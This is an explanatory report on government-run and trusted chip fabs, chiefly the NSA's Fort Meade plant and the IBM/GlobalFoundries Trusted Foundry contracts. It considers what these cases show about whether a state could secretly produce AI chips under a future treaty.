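# Trusted and classified chip fabs run by or for governments, and what they show about secret chip production

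## What a secure chip fab is, and what can be kept secret about it

A secure chip fab (fabrication plant) is a factory that makes integrated circuits under government controls on who may work there, who may see the designs and where the finished chips go. Some belong to governments, while others are commercial plants where vetted staff handle secret work alongside ordinary orders. Governments want them mainly for chips that the open market does not supply, such as circuits that encrypt military communications or parts that keep working under radiation inside a nuclear weapon.

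Secure fabs are also relevant to proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty. The most capable AI systems run on specialized chips, so several of the proposals would track every such chip from the factory onward. This raises the questions of whether a state that signed such a treaty could make chips in a fab that nobody else knew of, and what existing secure fabs can show about that.

Researchers who work on such agreements tend to doubt that a hidden fab could achieve much today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert fabs cannot now produce frontier AI chips, because the plants have to be so large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years, but to weaken if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates building a chip supply chain covertly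 as very difficult. Both judgments are based on what a modern plant requires. The plants that governments have built, guarded or concealed provide another kind of evidence, though it is seriously flawed.

Public evidence covers only the fabs that became known, so it probably makes fabs look easier to find than they are. *Defense Microelectronics* (2005) is a public survey of US military chip plants by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff toured the eight facilities that the Department of Defense had identified to them, a method that would have missed a ninth if the department had kept quiet about it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, had a similar problem when it mapped the world's fabs from commercial databases, with data running to September 2025. The databases sometimes picked up new investments in Chinese fabs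 only after the press had reported them, and the OECD thinks China's real capacity is likely higher than its own estimate. The documented cases can show how known plants kept or lost their secrets, and at what cost, but not how many fabs stayed hidden.

### How a chip is made

*Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (Singh, Sargent and Sutter, 2023), a report for the US Congress, divides production into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, test and packaging. One company may do all three, but often a "fabless" firm designs the chip and pays a foundry, a fab that builds other companies' designs, to make it.

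Engineers design the circuit in software. A mask maker then turns the design into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The masks are the design in physical form, so a fab that makes secret chips has to guard them as closely as the design files.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc that is usually silicon. In a step called lithography, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer, and shines light through a mask to print a pattern. Etching then removes material to match the pattern, and other machines deposit new layers or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab then repeats the cycle with the next mask. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a study of the fluorinated chemicals that fabs emit, describes the same repeated cycle of lithography, etching and deposition.

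A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) notes that there may be thousands. They are laid out in a grid, and a laser or saw cuts them apart along the narrow "streets" between them. Electrical tests show which dies work. The good ones go into packages, the housings that protect a chip and connect it to a circuit board. Packaging often happens at another company's plant, sometimes in another country, and a state that wanted to hide its chip-making would have to hide that step too.

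Yield is the share of dies that work. Dust can lower it, since a particle far too small to see can ruin a circuit. Fabs therefore make chips in cleanrooms, where the air is constantly filtered and staff wear protective suits. Under the older US standard that GAO used, a class 1000 room has no more than 1,000 particles larger than half a micron in each cubic foot of air, and a class 100 room has no more than 100.

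Capacity is usually given in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. An outsider who learned that number would still know little about output, which also depends on wafer size and on yield, the share of dies that work. A hypothetical fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month, with 300 dies on each, would ship 150,000 chips a month at a 50 percent yield and 30,000 at 10 percent, yet look much the same from outside. A 300-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimeter one, and according to the OECD all of today's advanced logic and memory fabs use the larger size.

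A node is the label for a manufacturing generation, such as 90 nanometers or 7 nanometers. A smaller number means denser circuits. The labels once tracked a real dimension on the chip, but Singh and colleagues point out that recent ones do not match any physical feature, and the OECD calls feature size a very rough proxy for how advanced a fab is. The node is still the quickest way to compare plants. For reference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips came from versions of the five-nanometer process used by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry.

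Each new node costs more than the last. Finer patterns need more precise lithography machines, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Denser chips also take more processing steps, each of which needs equipment and floor space and adds another chance of spoiling the wafer. Design costs rise too. Singh and colleagues put the cost of designing and prototyping a chip at about $51 million for 28 nanometers in 2011 and about $542 million for 5 nanometers in 2020.

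Most of this is fixed cost, which a commercial fab spreads over the millions of chips it sells. A government that needs only a few thousand chips cannot do that, and a fab whose existence is secret cannot openly sell its spare capacity. A government can reduce the cost by staying on old nodes. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a US defense body that runs a small fab for parts that industry no longer makes, told GAO that it kept its equipment costs low by using older technology and buying used machines.

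### Four things a state can hide

A "secret fab" can be one where the government hides the plant's existence, its capability (what it can make and how much), the designs it makes, or who receives the chips. A government can keep any one of these secret while the others are public, so the cases only make sense if the four are kept separate.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, ran its own fab at Fort Meade, Maryland. GAO's survey listed the fab's name, its location, the size and class of its cleanroom, and the estimated price of an upgrade. It described the product in little more than the words "cryptographic electronics", and its table has no column for node or output. The plant's existence was therefore public, while its designs stayed secret. Its capability was partly public at most, since the floor area puts a rough ceiling on volume.

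A fab's existence should be the hardest of the four to conceal. A fab is a large building with heavy air handling that steadily uses power, purified water and special gases, and it needs skilled staff who go home at night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes satellite imagery, insiders and inspections as ways to catch violators, and the first two don't require the suspected state's permission. The cases examine how well such methods worked against real secure fabs.

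A fab's capability is much easier to obscure, and outsiders misjudge it even when nobody is hiding anything. The OECD compared three lists of the nodes at which Samsung's foundry business makes logic chips. Samsung's website listed eleven nodes, one commercial database listed five, and another listed eight. Only two nodes, 3 and 28 nanometers, appear on all three lists. One of the databases also records a single feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can produce, which tends to inflate estimates of advanced capacity. If sources disagree this much about a company that publishes its nodes, a government would find it easy to understate what its own fab can do.

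Designs are probably the easiest thing to protect. A fab can run a secret design between two public ones, on the same machines, with no change visible from a satellite. Scher and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell a chip's function from its outward characteristics, but they think present-day AI chips would be recognizable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

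The recipients of a fab's chips can be secret or public, whether or not the fab itself is secret. GAO could report openly that a Navy fab in San Diego, which closed in 2004, had made radiation-hardened circuits for the Trident missile. Under an AI agreement, the recipient would matter a lot, because a chip diverted from a well-known plant to an unmonitored data center is as useful there as one from a hidden fab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspections of known fabs that would check whether a plant has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims, and whether it makes or distributes chips without authorization.

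### Trusted, classified and undeclared

Three adjectives come up constantly with secure fabs, and they do not mean the same thing.

A trusted foundry is a fab that the US Department of Defense has accredited, through its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), to make chips under controls on people, data and material. The best-known example is IBM, which took on chip production for the NSA in the 2000s. The existence of a trusted foundry is public. The controls guard against theft and tampering, and many of the chips that need this protection are not secret.

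Classified production means making chips whose design or purpose is secret. The term describes only the work, so the building itself need not be secret. The Fort Meade fab, for example, did classified production at a published address.

An undeclared fab is one that a party to an agreement was required to report but did not. No agreement limiting AI chips is in force, so this example is hypothetical. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips, and would stop production wherever monitoring was unworkable. If a party accepted those terms and then set up a chip production line inside an ordinary electronics factory without reporting it, it would have an undeclared fab.

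The vocabulary of declared and undeclared facilities comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, how inspectors check those declarations, and how a separate effort looks for undeclared facilities, which it equates with secret ones. For chip fabs, the two terms don't always mean the same thing. A party to an agreement could fail to declare a plant that every satellite operator can see, and a state that has signed no agreement can run a secret fab without violating one.

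This is why the American record, though by far the best documented, bears only indirectly on whether chip-making can be hidden. It consists largely of trusted foundries and classified production in known plants. The fact that a fab protected its designs for decades does not show that anyone could have hidden the building. The Soviet and Chinese cases are more relevant to that question.

### Clearances and ownership

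A known plant protects a secret design mostly by controlling who learns about it. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Holders normally also need a work-related reason to see the information, and they face prosecution if they disclose it. In a fab, the people who prepare the masks for classified designs need clearances, and so do the test engineers, who have to know what a chip should do to tell whether it works. Someone who maintains the air filters may not need to know anything about the product. These rules limit how many people know the design, but all the staff still know that the plant exists.

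Who owns and runs a fab affects which secrets can practically be kept. In the government-operated model, the state owns the fab and a government agency runs it, as with the NSA's and DMEA's plants. Few outsiders need to come near the work, but taxpayers pay the full cost of each new process node.

In the contractor-operated model, an outside organization manages a plant on government property. One example is Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which makes radiation-hardened chips and works mainly for the US Department of Energy. Sandia is legally a federally funded research and development center. According to GAO, a university, nonprofit or industrial firm may run such a center as an autonomous organization or as a distinct unit of a parent organization. The government keeps control of the site, while the contractor hires and manages engineers the way a company or university would.

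In the remaining model, secure work is done inside a commercial fab. The company's ordinary customers cover much of the equipment cost, and the government pays for access and extra security. Such a fab has suppliers, competitors and often shareholders, so its existence cannot be secret, and the company advertises its process nodes to attract customers. The government can still hope to hide the chips' designs and who receives them. The United States was moving to this arrangement at the time of GAO's survey. The NSA had estimated that equipping its own fab for the next generation of circuits would cost $1.7 billion. It planned to phase the fab out in 2006 and have IBM make the chips, under a contract whose price included the security that classified circuits require.

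## The National Security Agency's own fab at Fort Meade

The NSA's fab, called the Special Processing Laboratory, was on the agency's headquarters campus in Maryland. It made secret chips from 1991 until at least the mid-2000s, in a building that was publicly known. Few agencies are as secretive as the NSA, so the case gives some idea of which facts about a fab even such an owner lets out, and why.

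### Why a code-making agency wanted its own fab

Encryption equipment often depends on application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a single use or customer. The NSA could in principle have ordered them from a commercial chipmaker. *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), a DoD Inspector General audit that gives the best account of why it did not, found that the firms able to make good ASICs did not want to comply with the NSA's security requirements and delivery schedules. In fiscal year 1983 the agency decided it needed its own plant.

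Small orders probably made the firms more reluctant. On a web page about its research, the NSA described its circuits as usually highly classified and made in small lots. A commercial fab that took such an order would have had to vet staff and guard masks to sell only a few wafers.

Another reason for the fab was the need for old parts. Rhea reported in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, a late-1990s trade-press article, that the agency particularly needed components that commercial firms were unable or unwilling to make. The military often has this problem because, as GAO noted, the Pentagon supports its systems for many years or even decades, far longer than most chips stay in production.

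Some outsiders suspected another motive. In 1994 Michael Wilson, who ran a firm called the Nemesis Group, wrote on an internet mailing list that the NSA did not trust the undocumented parts of commercial chips. The fear that a supplier might hide something in a circuit later became one of the main official arguments for trusted foundries. The Inspector General's auditors did not list it among the reasons for building this fab.

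The fab may also have served the agency's codebreakers, who use some of the world's largest computers. In an internal history declassified in 2011, the NSA wrote that its supercomputing gave it "a great demand for microchips", and it appears to have withheld the next passage. However, a codebreaking machine needs large numbers of fast chips, and an agency can buy those without telling the seller what they are for. In *NSA Wafer Fab*, a post to the same mailing list, May (1994) argued that the NSA would be foolish to make such chips in a small, aging plant when it could buy 1,000 or 10,000 of them on the market. But the design of a code-making chip is itself secret, so the agency needs a manufacturer it trusts.

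The NSA sent Congress its justification for the building in January 1983. Construction ran from 1986 to 1990, and the plant was fully operational in January 1991, eight years after the request. According to the DoD Inspector General, constructing the building and installing the equipment cost about $125 million. The auditors estimated that a commercial chip plant cost $175 million to $1 billion, so this was a small fab by the standards of the time.

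The NSA relied on National Semiconductor, a large Californian chipmaker, to equip the plant and supply the manufacturing technology. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) says National ran the fab under an NSA technology-transfer program, and Rhea also wrote that the company operated it from 1990. But the Inspector General's auditors wrote that National operated it only until January 1991, when the NSA took control. The auditors had read the fab's operational support contract, so they are probably right about who was formally in charge, though National's people may well have kept working there. On either account, a publicly traded company knew about the plant from early on.

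### What the fab could make

The production line was in a 20,000-square-foot class 10 cleanroom, a stricter grade than class 100. The agency packaged chips in an adjacent 4,800-square-foot class 1000 area. Staff made the masks, processed the wafers, assembled and tested the chips, and assembled circuit boards in the same building. A classified design could therefore go from a computer file to a finished board without leaving the NSA's custody.

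Most of the public production figures come from a sales talk that Leland Miller, the NSA's marketing director for microelectronics, gave at a conference in Virginia. Rhea reported that the plant was by then worth more than $200 million. Equipment bought later might explain the increase over the auditors' $125 million, but that explanation isn't in either source. The fab started about 1,000 wafers a month, each 6 inches across and a quarter of the area of today's 300-millimeter wafers. Output had risen from 350,000 dies to 450,000 over the previous year, compared with about 3,000 when the fab began. Yields were around 15 percent for large dies and 80 to 90 percent for small ones, which Miller called comparable to the industry average.

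About 150 designs were in production at once. An order typically took 12 weeks, so at 1,000 wafer starts a month the fab would have had roughly 2,800 wafers in process at any time, or an average of fewer than 20 per design. That is less than one ordinary batch, since the Inspector General's auditors wrote that chipmakers normally processed wafers in batches of 25 to 50.

If the 450,000 chips were a full year's production, the fab got fewer than 40 working dies from each wafer it started. A 6-inch wafer can hold several hundred small chips, so either most of the wafers carried large chips with poor yields, or many were used for tests and prototypes. An outsider who had counted the wafers could easily have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten.

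The fab offered nodes of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 micron, or 1,000 to 500 nanometers. It began at 1 micron, which was respectable in 1991, and in 1995 the auditors still described 0.8 to 1 micron as normal for chip plants. But by 1994, according to May, a few fabs in Japan and the United States had reached 0.4 micron, and Intel was spending $1.3 billion on a 0.25-micron plant in Arizona due for completion in 1996 or 1997. If Intel kept to that schedule, the NSA's best process was about two generations behind by the time Miller was advertising it.

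By then the agency was using finer outside technology for at least one project. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NSA cryptography project uses National Semiconductor technology* (1998) describes a cryptographic processor that Motorola engineers were developing for the NSA. They chose National's 0.35-micron process, which was finer than anything Miller listed for Fort Meade.

Miller said that the fab would move to 0.22 micron, with six layers of metal wiring instead of two or three, by July 2000. No public source appears to confirm that it did. The Pentagon wrote in 2005 that the fab could not supply cutting-edge parts, but this doesn't show whether the upgrade happened, because a 0.22-micron line could not have supplied them by then either.

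Even a visit did not give outsiders a clear picture of the fab's capability. GAO staff toured the plant for their 2005 survey and classed it as a producer of leading-edge technology, unlike DMEA's fab, which made discontinued parts. A month before GAO's report came out, the Pentagon had told Congress that the NSA's plant had fallen behind.

### Idle machines and a trade booth

The DoD Inspector General found in 1995 that the NSA was not making full use of the fab. The agency bought its unclassified chips from commercial sources, and managers had not considered whether their own plant could make them. The auditors recommended that the agency find out. Their draft report had given broader advice to make unclassified chips at the fab. The Air Force objected to the draft because buying the chips was often much cheaper, since commercial plants spread labor and overhead over far more orders.

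The rest of the military offered little business. The auditors estimated that defense organizations bought fewer than 8,000 ASICs directly from chipmakers in fiscal year 1993, though others arrived already mounted on circuit boards. The Pentagon had also tried to develop a cheaper kind of plant for such small orders. It and Texas Instruments spent about $86 million on flexible manufacturing techniques that were supposed to make possible a $30 million fab producing 50,000 chips a year. By 1995, none of the organizations that had considered buying one still planned to. The auditors thought only the NSA had shown a need for such a plant, and it already had a fab with spare capacity.

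The agency had meanwhile begun looking for customers. It started exhibiting at specialized technical conferences in 1993, and by the summer of 1997 it had appointed Miller its first director of marketing for microelectronics. Wirbel (1997), in *National Security Agency markets commercial ASICs*, described a large NSA booth at a Colorado engineering conference on radiation effects. The agency offered design services and a library of more than 100 standard cells, ready-made circuit blocks that a customer could combine into a chip.

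Terry Brown, the NSA's deputy chief of microelectronics, told Wirbel that any customer would still need a government sponsor. But representatives of Harris Semiconductor and UTMC Microelectronic Systems, two companies at the conference, wondered how and why a secret government agency would compete with them.

The NSA named some of its customers. Miller told Rhea that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California had ordered radiation-hardened parts, and Sandia and a Navy laboratory in San Diego had also used the fab. He identified the others only as "the intelligence community". Wirbel also named Mykotronx, a division of a private company, as a partner in encryption chips. Rhea's article ended with telephone and fax numbers for readers who wanted to know more.

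The underuse may have driven the publicity, although the dates fit only loosely, because the conference stands began in the same year as the audit and two years before its recommendation. The NSA had a clear incentive to publicize the plant. A fab costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, and the NSA could not fill the gap with outside orders unless potential customers knew what the plant could do.

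### What the agency kept back

The designs and most of the intelligence customers stayed secret. Although Miller gave out figures on the fab, no public document appears to show which encryption systems used its chips or how many each received. Even a list of the 150 designs in process would have helped a foreign intelligence service work out which American systems were about to change.

The NSA also kept much of the plant's management information secret. The Inspector General's auditors marked their 1995 report "For Official Use Only", and the public did not get a copy until April 2024, after a Freedom of Information Act request. The released version gives the cost of the fab and the size and class of its cleanroom, but omits almost all of the text on how many ASICs the NSA needed, how heavily it used the plant and how much the plant could make. Officials justified the deletions partly by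 citing a law that protects information about the agency's organization and functions.

Some of this secrecy seems to be habit, since Miller had given the trade press a figure for wafer starts in the 1990s. The withheld pages may contain more sensitive details, such as how much capacity went to particular programs.

The fab's headcount and running costs do not appear to be public either. The auditors had seen the monthly management reports, and a related 1994 audit examined whether staff working near toxic chemicals and gases should receive extra pay. But no staff total or annual budget can be read in the released copy. The $125 million and $200 million figures therefore cover the plant but not its operating costs, which would have included a cleared workforce and a continuing contract with National Semiconductor.

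The location of a second site was at least partly secret. The NSA openly named a Microelectronics Research Laboratory, which experimented with new materials and finer features, but two trade reporters writing within a few years of each other described its location differently. Wirbel could place it only at an undisclosed address in Maryland, while Rhea described it as part of the Fort Meade facility.

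Congress knew more about the fab than the public did. It had received the original construction request, and the auditors later answered a congressional inquiry into equipment purchases for the fab. They addressed copies of their report to eleven committees and subcommittees, whose members would have seen at least some of what the NSA later removed. A democratic government with a fab like this produces many budget requests, contracts and audits, and officials have to decide each time how much to release.

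### What outsiders knew before 1993

The years before the first conference stand matter most to the question of concealment, because the NSA was then building and starting up the fab without advertising it. The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from the 1994 exchange on the cypherpunks mailing list in which Wilson gave his view of the agency's motives. The list's members promoted the private use of strong encryption and took a close interest in the NSA.

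Wilson had been studying purchase records from the Maryland Procurement Office, through which the NSA buys equipment. He wrote that the records helped confirm that the agency had set up its own chip plant, and that he had just found them missing from some databases that used to hold them. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, replied in *Re: 'Black' budget purchases* (1994) that the NSA's contract with National Semiconductor for a plant on its site had been "common knowledge since 1989-90".

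If May remembered correctly, people learned of the fab while builders were finishing it, about a year before it was fully operational. But his message is one person's recollection, written four years later, and by "common knowledge" he may have meant common among chip engineers and people who followed the NSA. It does not show how he or others found out. There is also no sign that outsiders knew of the fab between 1986 and 1988, when the building was going up, though someone may well have known and left no record.

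There is also no sign that the NSA tried to hide the building. It hired a well-known company and asked Congress for the money in 1983, three years before work began, though it is unclear whether the public could have read that request. The early history is therefore a poor test of how long a determined state could conceal a fab. A guarded campus full of other large buildings would be a fairly good place to hide one, because a satellite image would show only another roof. But the builders, the equipment suppliers, the chip company's staff or purchase records like those Wilson was reading could still reveal it.

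May, an industry veteran, knew who had built the fab, where it was and roughly when it was built, but his guesses about what it could do were less reliable. He thought its cleanroom was "almost certainly not" class 10, but it was. He supposed that the fab worked at 1 to 1.5 microns, which may have been an underestimate, since it began at 1 micron and was offering 0.5 micron three years after he wrote. He also believed that it mainly made chips to store encryption keys, but no public record shows whether he was right.

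### The $1.7 billion upgrade

According to the DoD Inspector General, a chip plant could become obsolete in about three years. The NSA's fab lasted much longer, partly because many of its customers wanted old parts. But the agency also needed new ones, and by the early 2000s it had to decide whether to rebuild.

The decision appears in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, an unclassified budget document from February 2005. The department put the cost of an initial upgrade to keep pace with the NSA's next generation of requirements at $1.7 billion, which it called "beyond NSA's means". GAO explained that the figure covered work on the building as well as new equipment. It was more than 13 times what the agency had paid for the original plant, without adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon's outside science advisers also judged in 2005 that keeping the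 fab current was prohibitively expensive.

If an upgraded fab had made 450,000 dies a year, as the old one did in the late 1990s, and stayed current for three years, the $1.7 billion would have come to about $1,260 per die, before wages, materials or power. On the same assumptions, the original $125 million comes to about $93 per die. Both figures are rough illustrations, because a new process would have changed the output.

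The NSA could have saved money by staying on old nodes, as DMEA does, but the Department of Defense argued that they were inadequate for encryption and secure communications, where a newer generation of chips could give a significant military advantage. Some systems could meet their targets for size, weight and power only with the most advanced chips. The NSA therefore turned to a commercial supplier, IBM, while its own fab continued for a time with its existing processes.

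The fab's closing date is hard to establish. GAO wrote in March 2005 that the NSA planned to phase the fab out in 2006. In its 2005 budget document, the Pentagon noted that the agency's director had ordered wafer and mask production there to continue at least through fiscal year 2006, which ended that September. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) repeated this in February 2006 and seems to be the last dated public evidence that the fab was still running.

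The fab did eventually close. *Defense Speak Interpreted*, a column in the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, reports that upgrades became too expensive, but it does not give a year for the closure. The NSA still listed the Special Processing Lab among its campus facilities on a museum page copied in September 2008, though the page may have been out of date. The planned date of 2006 is plausible, but the NSA does not appear to have announced when the fab made its last wafer.

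## The Trusted Foundry contracts with IBM and GlobalFoundries

The US government buys secret and sensitive chips from a commercial fab through the Trusted Foundry Program. The program began in 2004, when the NSA needed a source of chips that was cheaper than rebuilding its own fab at Fort Meade. It contracted with IBM for work at two plants, in Essex Junction, near Burlington, Vermont, and in East Fishkill, New York. GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned, bought both plants in 2015 and took over the manufacturing.

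Besides secrecy, the Pentagon wanted protection against sabotage. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a panel of outside advisers, warned that a hostile foundry could copy a classified design, add a "Trojan horse" (a hidden circuit that does something the designer never intended), or shift the spacing of a few lines so that the chip wore out early. The panel thought that neither electrical tests nor taking sample chips apart would reliably reveal such changes. Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, told the panel that non-destructive tests were unlikely to verify a chip from a foreign supplier. The Pentagon therefore had to control how its chips were made.

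### A secret design on a shared production line

The customer, often a defense contractor, designs the chip. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) gives the customer access to GlobalFoundries' design kits, which describe what each process can make, and to a library of ready-made circuit blocks, according to *Foundry Flow*, its guide for program users. The customer finishes the design with ordinary commercial software and hands over a layout file, which records the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The file does not have to include the chip's purpose, although a skilled engineer could probably work out a good deal from the shapes.

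The designer and the fab need a safe way to exchange that file. The Department of Defense set aside part of the program's first budget to buy dedicated secure communications equipment and to modify the Burlington plant so it could handle classified work. It planned to do the same at East Fishkill a year later.

A mask shop, which needs the same protection as the fab, then turns the file into masks. In 2018 GlobalFoundries supplied the program's most advanced masks. That year the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reported that the government wanted a second source able to make masks for 14 nanometers. Photronics, an independent mask maker interested in the work, was accredited only down to 150 nanometers.

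Commercial and defense wafers can go through the same production line. Semiconductor Engineering wrote that the program kept certain portions of the defense work separate from the rest of the fab, but did not say which. The transport system in a modern fab makes it easier to share a line. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a report based on visits to chip companies, describes wafers moving in batches of 25 inside sealed carriers. Someone watching a carrier would have trouble telling whether it held commercial or defense wafers.

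DMEA also asks its suppliers for a "chain of custody", a record of who has held the design, masks and wafers at each stage. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation from a defense industry association, lists written custody procedures and internal and external audits among the accreditation requirements. According to the Defense Science Board's report, unclassified trusted parts get the same accountability controls as classified ones because an enemy could sabotage either.

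Scrap is also a risk because a broken wafer or worn-out mask still carries the design. A secure fab presumably has to count its rejects and then destroy them or return them to the customer. No public document appears to describe how IBM or GlobalFoundries does this.

After a prototype run, the customer typically receives loose dies or whole wafers that nobody has tested for function. This helps with secrecy, because the fab's staff don't need to learn what the chip is supposed to do. GlobalFoundries can arrange packaging at an IBM plant in Bromont, Canada. David McCann, GlobalFoundries' head of packaging research and operations, told Semiconductor Engineering that the plant could handle Trusted Foundry work. Even this program can therefore use a foreign site for packaging, although it is unclear how much classified work goes there.

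### How many people need a clearance

The 2004 contract's security controls provided for clearances up to Secret, the middle of the three main US levels, although the NSA had described its own circuits as usually highly classified. Either the designs were classified no higher than Secret by the time they reached IBM, or the most sensitive ones went elsewhere, perhaps to Fort Meade while that fab was still running. The clearance level seems to have stayed the same since. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DMEA asks Globalfoundries to continue providing trusted microelectronics for trusted military applications* reports that GlobalFoundries held a Secret clearance for its facilities. The Muse's *Supply Chain Security Specialist*, an IBM job advertisement for Essex Junction, makes the offer conditional on a Secret clearance.

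According to the notes with a presentation on the contract that Chuck Varney of the NSA gave the Defense Science Board, "the more fully automated" the plant, "the fewer people necessary" who hold clearances. Operators in an older fab carry wafers between machines and may see the patterns on them. In an automated fab, software-controlled equipment moves the wafers in sealed carriers, so the cleared group can shrink to those who prepare the masks, control the production data or examine defective wafers.

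If that is right, the newest fabs may be the easiest places to manufacture a secret design, although automation does much less to hide the plant itself.

There does not seem to be a published count of cleared staff at any of the program's fabs. Military & Aerospace Electronics mentions only "a cleared group of employees". About 3,000 people worked at Essex Junction in 2016, according to Vermont Public's *GlobalFoundries Secures a Contract With the Pentagon* (2016), but that figure includes everyone who made commercial chips.

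HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003-HQ072726FE051*, a page on a commercial website that republishes federal contract data, estimates that a one-year order from 2026 would occupy the equivalent of 174 full-time workers. That number probably isn't a count of actual workers. The order was worth $26.5 million, or about $152,000 per worker, so the website may have calculated it from the price. The page does not estimate how many of the 174 would hold clearances.

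### Take or pay

Under the 2004 contract, the government paid for a fixed amount of access to IBM's fabs each year and lost whatever it did not use. It could use this access for prototype runs, each with a set of masks and an expedited half batch of wafers, for full production runs, or for licenses to put ready-made circuit blocks into its designs. It could swap one for another as long as the yearly total stayed the same. The government could also renew the contract every year until fiscal 2013.

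Finer nodes cost more than coarser ones, and silicon-germanium chips cost more than ordinary silicon ones, but the price of a given process usually fell each year. IBM kept a process only while it was commercially viable, typically for about ten years. It had to give two years' notice before retiring one so that military programs could place a last order, which meant guessing how many spares the military would ever need.

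Without the guarantee, IBM would have had little reason to accept such a customer. Radack and colleagues found that small orders disrupt a large fab. Some machines need a new setup for each product, and every customer with a complex design takes up engineers' time that could go to a bigger customer. Under take-or-pay, IBM was paid even if a weapons program finished its design late, and the government got a place in a production line where it would otherwise have had no influence.

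The initial cost was modest. In February 2005 the Department of Defense planned to spend $30.0 million in fiscal 2005 and $31.7 million in fiscal 2006. The published budget document still contains a drafting note to repeat the same funding line and label it as NSA support, which suggests that the NSA was going to match those sums. A year later the Department of Defense revised its share to $22.4 million and $31.2 million. The first year's money was mainly for preparing the Burlington plant and making prototypes for the armed services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

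The 2005 plan ran to fiscal 2011, and the department's share was about $275 million. If the NSA had matched that every year, the total would have been about $550 million over seven years, about a third of the $1.7 billion estimate for upgrading the Fort Meade fab. The upgraded fab would also have needed staff and materials, so this comparison probably understates the saving, although the government would have owned the fab at the end.

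Later budgets varied. The Department of Defense recorded $53.0 million for fiscal 2010, including $10 million that Congress had added, and $35.5 million for 2011. In 2010 the program began its first multi-project wafer run at 32 nanometers, then about the most advanced generation in production. In such a run, several customers put their designs on one set of masks and share its cost. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs* describes the alternative, a dedicated run, in which one customer buys the whole printed area for a limited number of wafers. Sharing makes a prototype affordable, but it puts several secret designs on one wafer, and someone has to cut them apart and send each to the right owner.

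### Accredited suppliers

IBM could not supply everything. Military systems also use chips made with older processes that IBM had dropped or never offered, and every chip needs masks, packaging and tests. By 2006 the Department of Defense had planned for the NSA, DMEA and the Defense Security Service to start assessing other companies, and Semiconductor Engineering dates the wider program to 2007. Accreditation allowed these "trusted suppliers" to compete for work that required it, but did not guarantee them orders.

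The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies for eight kinds of service, from design and mask making to packaging and testing. According to the agency's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a trusted source must keep a chain of custody, pose no reasonable threat of a break in supply, prevent tampering, and protect chips from reverse engineering. In practice, it needs cleared buildings and staff, and records showing that it follows its own procedures.

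Category 1A is the highest grade of accreditation. *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), from the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), ties it to Mission Assurance Category 1, the Defense Department's label for systems whose failure would most damage military operations. DMEA issued a Category 1A certificate to BAE Systems, a defense contractor with its own fab, and BAE had to renew it after two years. Category 2 is a lower grade. Semiconductor Engineering described a Category 2 fab as one that takes measures to protect the integrity of its chips but doesn't have full trusted status.

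A Pentagon instruction requires custom chips for critical systems to come from an accredited supplier if they are made for a specific military use. The rule doesn't cover standard commercial chips, which leaves a large gap. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), for example, are standard chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Xilinx sold many FPGAs to the military and had them made by TSMC in Taiwan. David Gamba, who ran Xilinx's defense business, told Semiconductor Engineering that the fab learned nothing about the customer's design because the customer loaded it later.

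FPGAs therefore keep a design secret without a cleared fab, but they are bulky and inefficient. The Defense Science Board's report includes Lockheed Martin's comparison of FPGAs and custom chips for a space system. Development with FPGAs would have cost $1.5 million and taken 5 months, compared with $30 million and 27 months for custom chips. But the FPGA version would have weighed 412 pounds instead of 260 and used 4,200 watts instead of 2,600. The extra weight and power use can rule out FPGAs on a satellite or missile, so there is still demand for custom chips from secure fabs.

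By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, according to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), a summary of testimony to Congress. Of these, only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the Pentagon needed. Four years later, when GlobalFoundries had IBM's fabs, Semiconductor Engineering found that the other trusted suppliers reached only 90 nanometers.

### Why IBM had no rivals

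The main reason was the small size of the military's orders. In the mid-1960s the Department of Defense bought more than half of all integrated circuits, and chipmakers competed for its business. By 2016 its share was just under 1 percent, according to Radack and colleagues. They estimated that a fab for the next node would cost more than $10 billion and stay at the leading edge for about five years. To recover that cost, a company typically processes 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. A batch of 25 wafers can hold about 100,000 small chips, far more than most military programs need.

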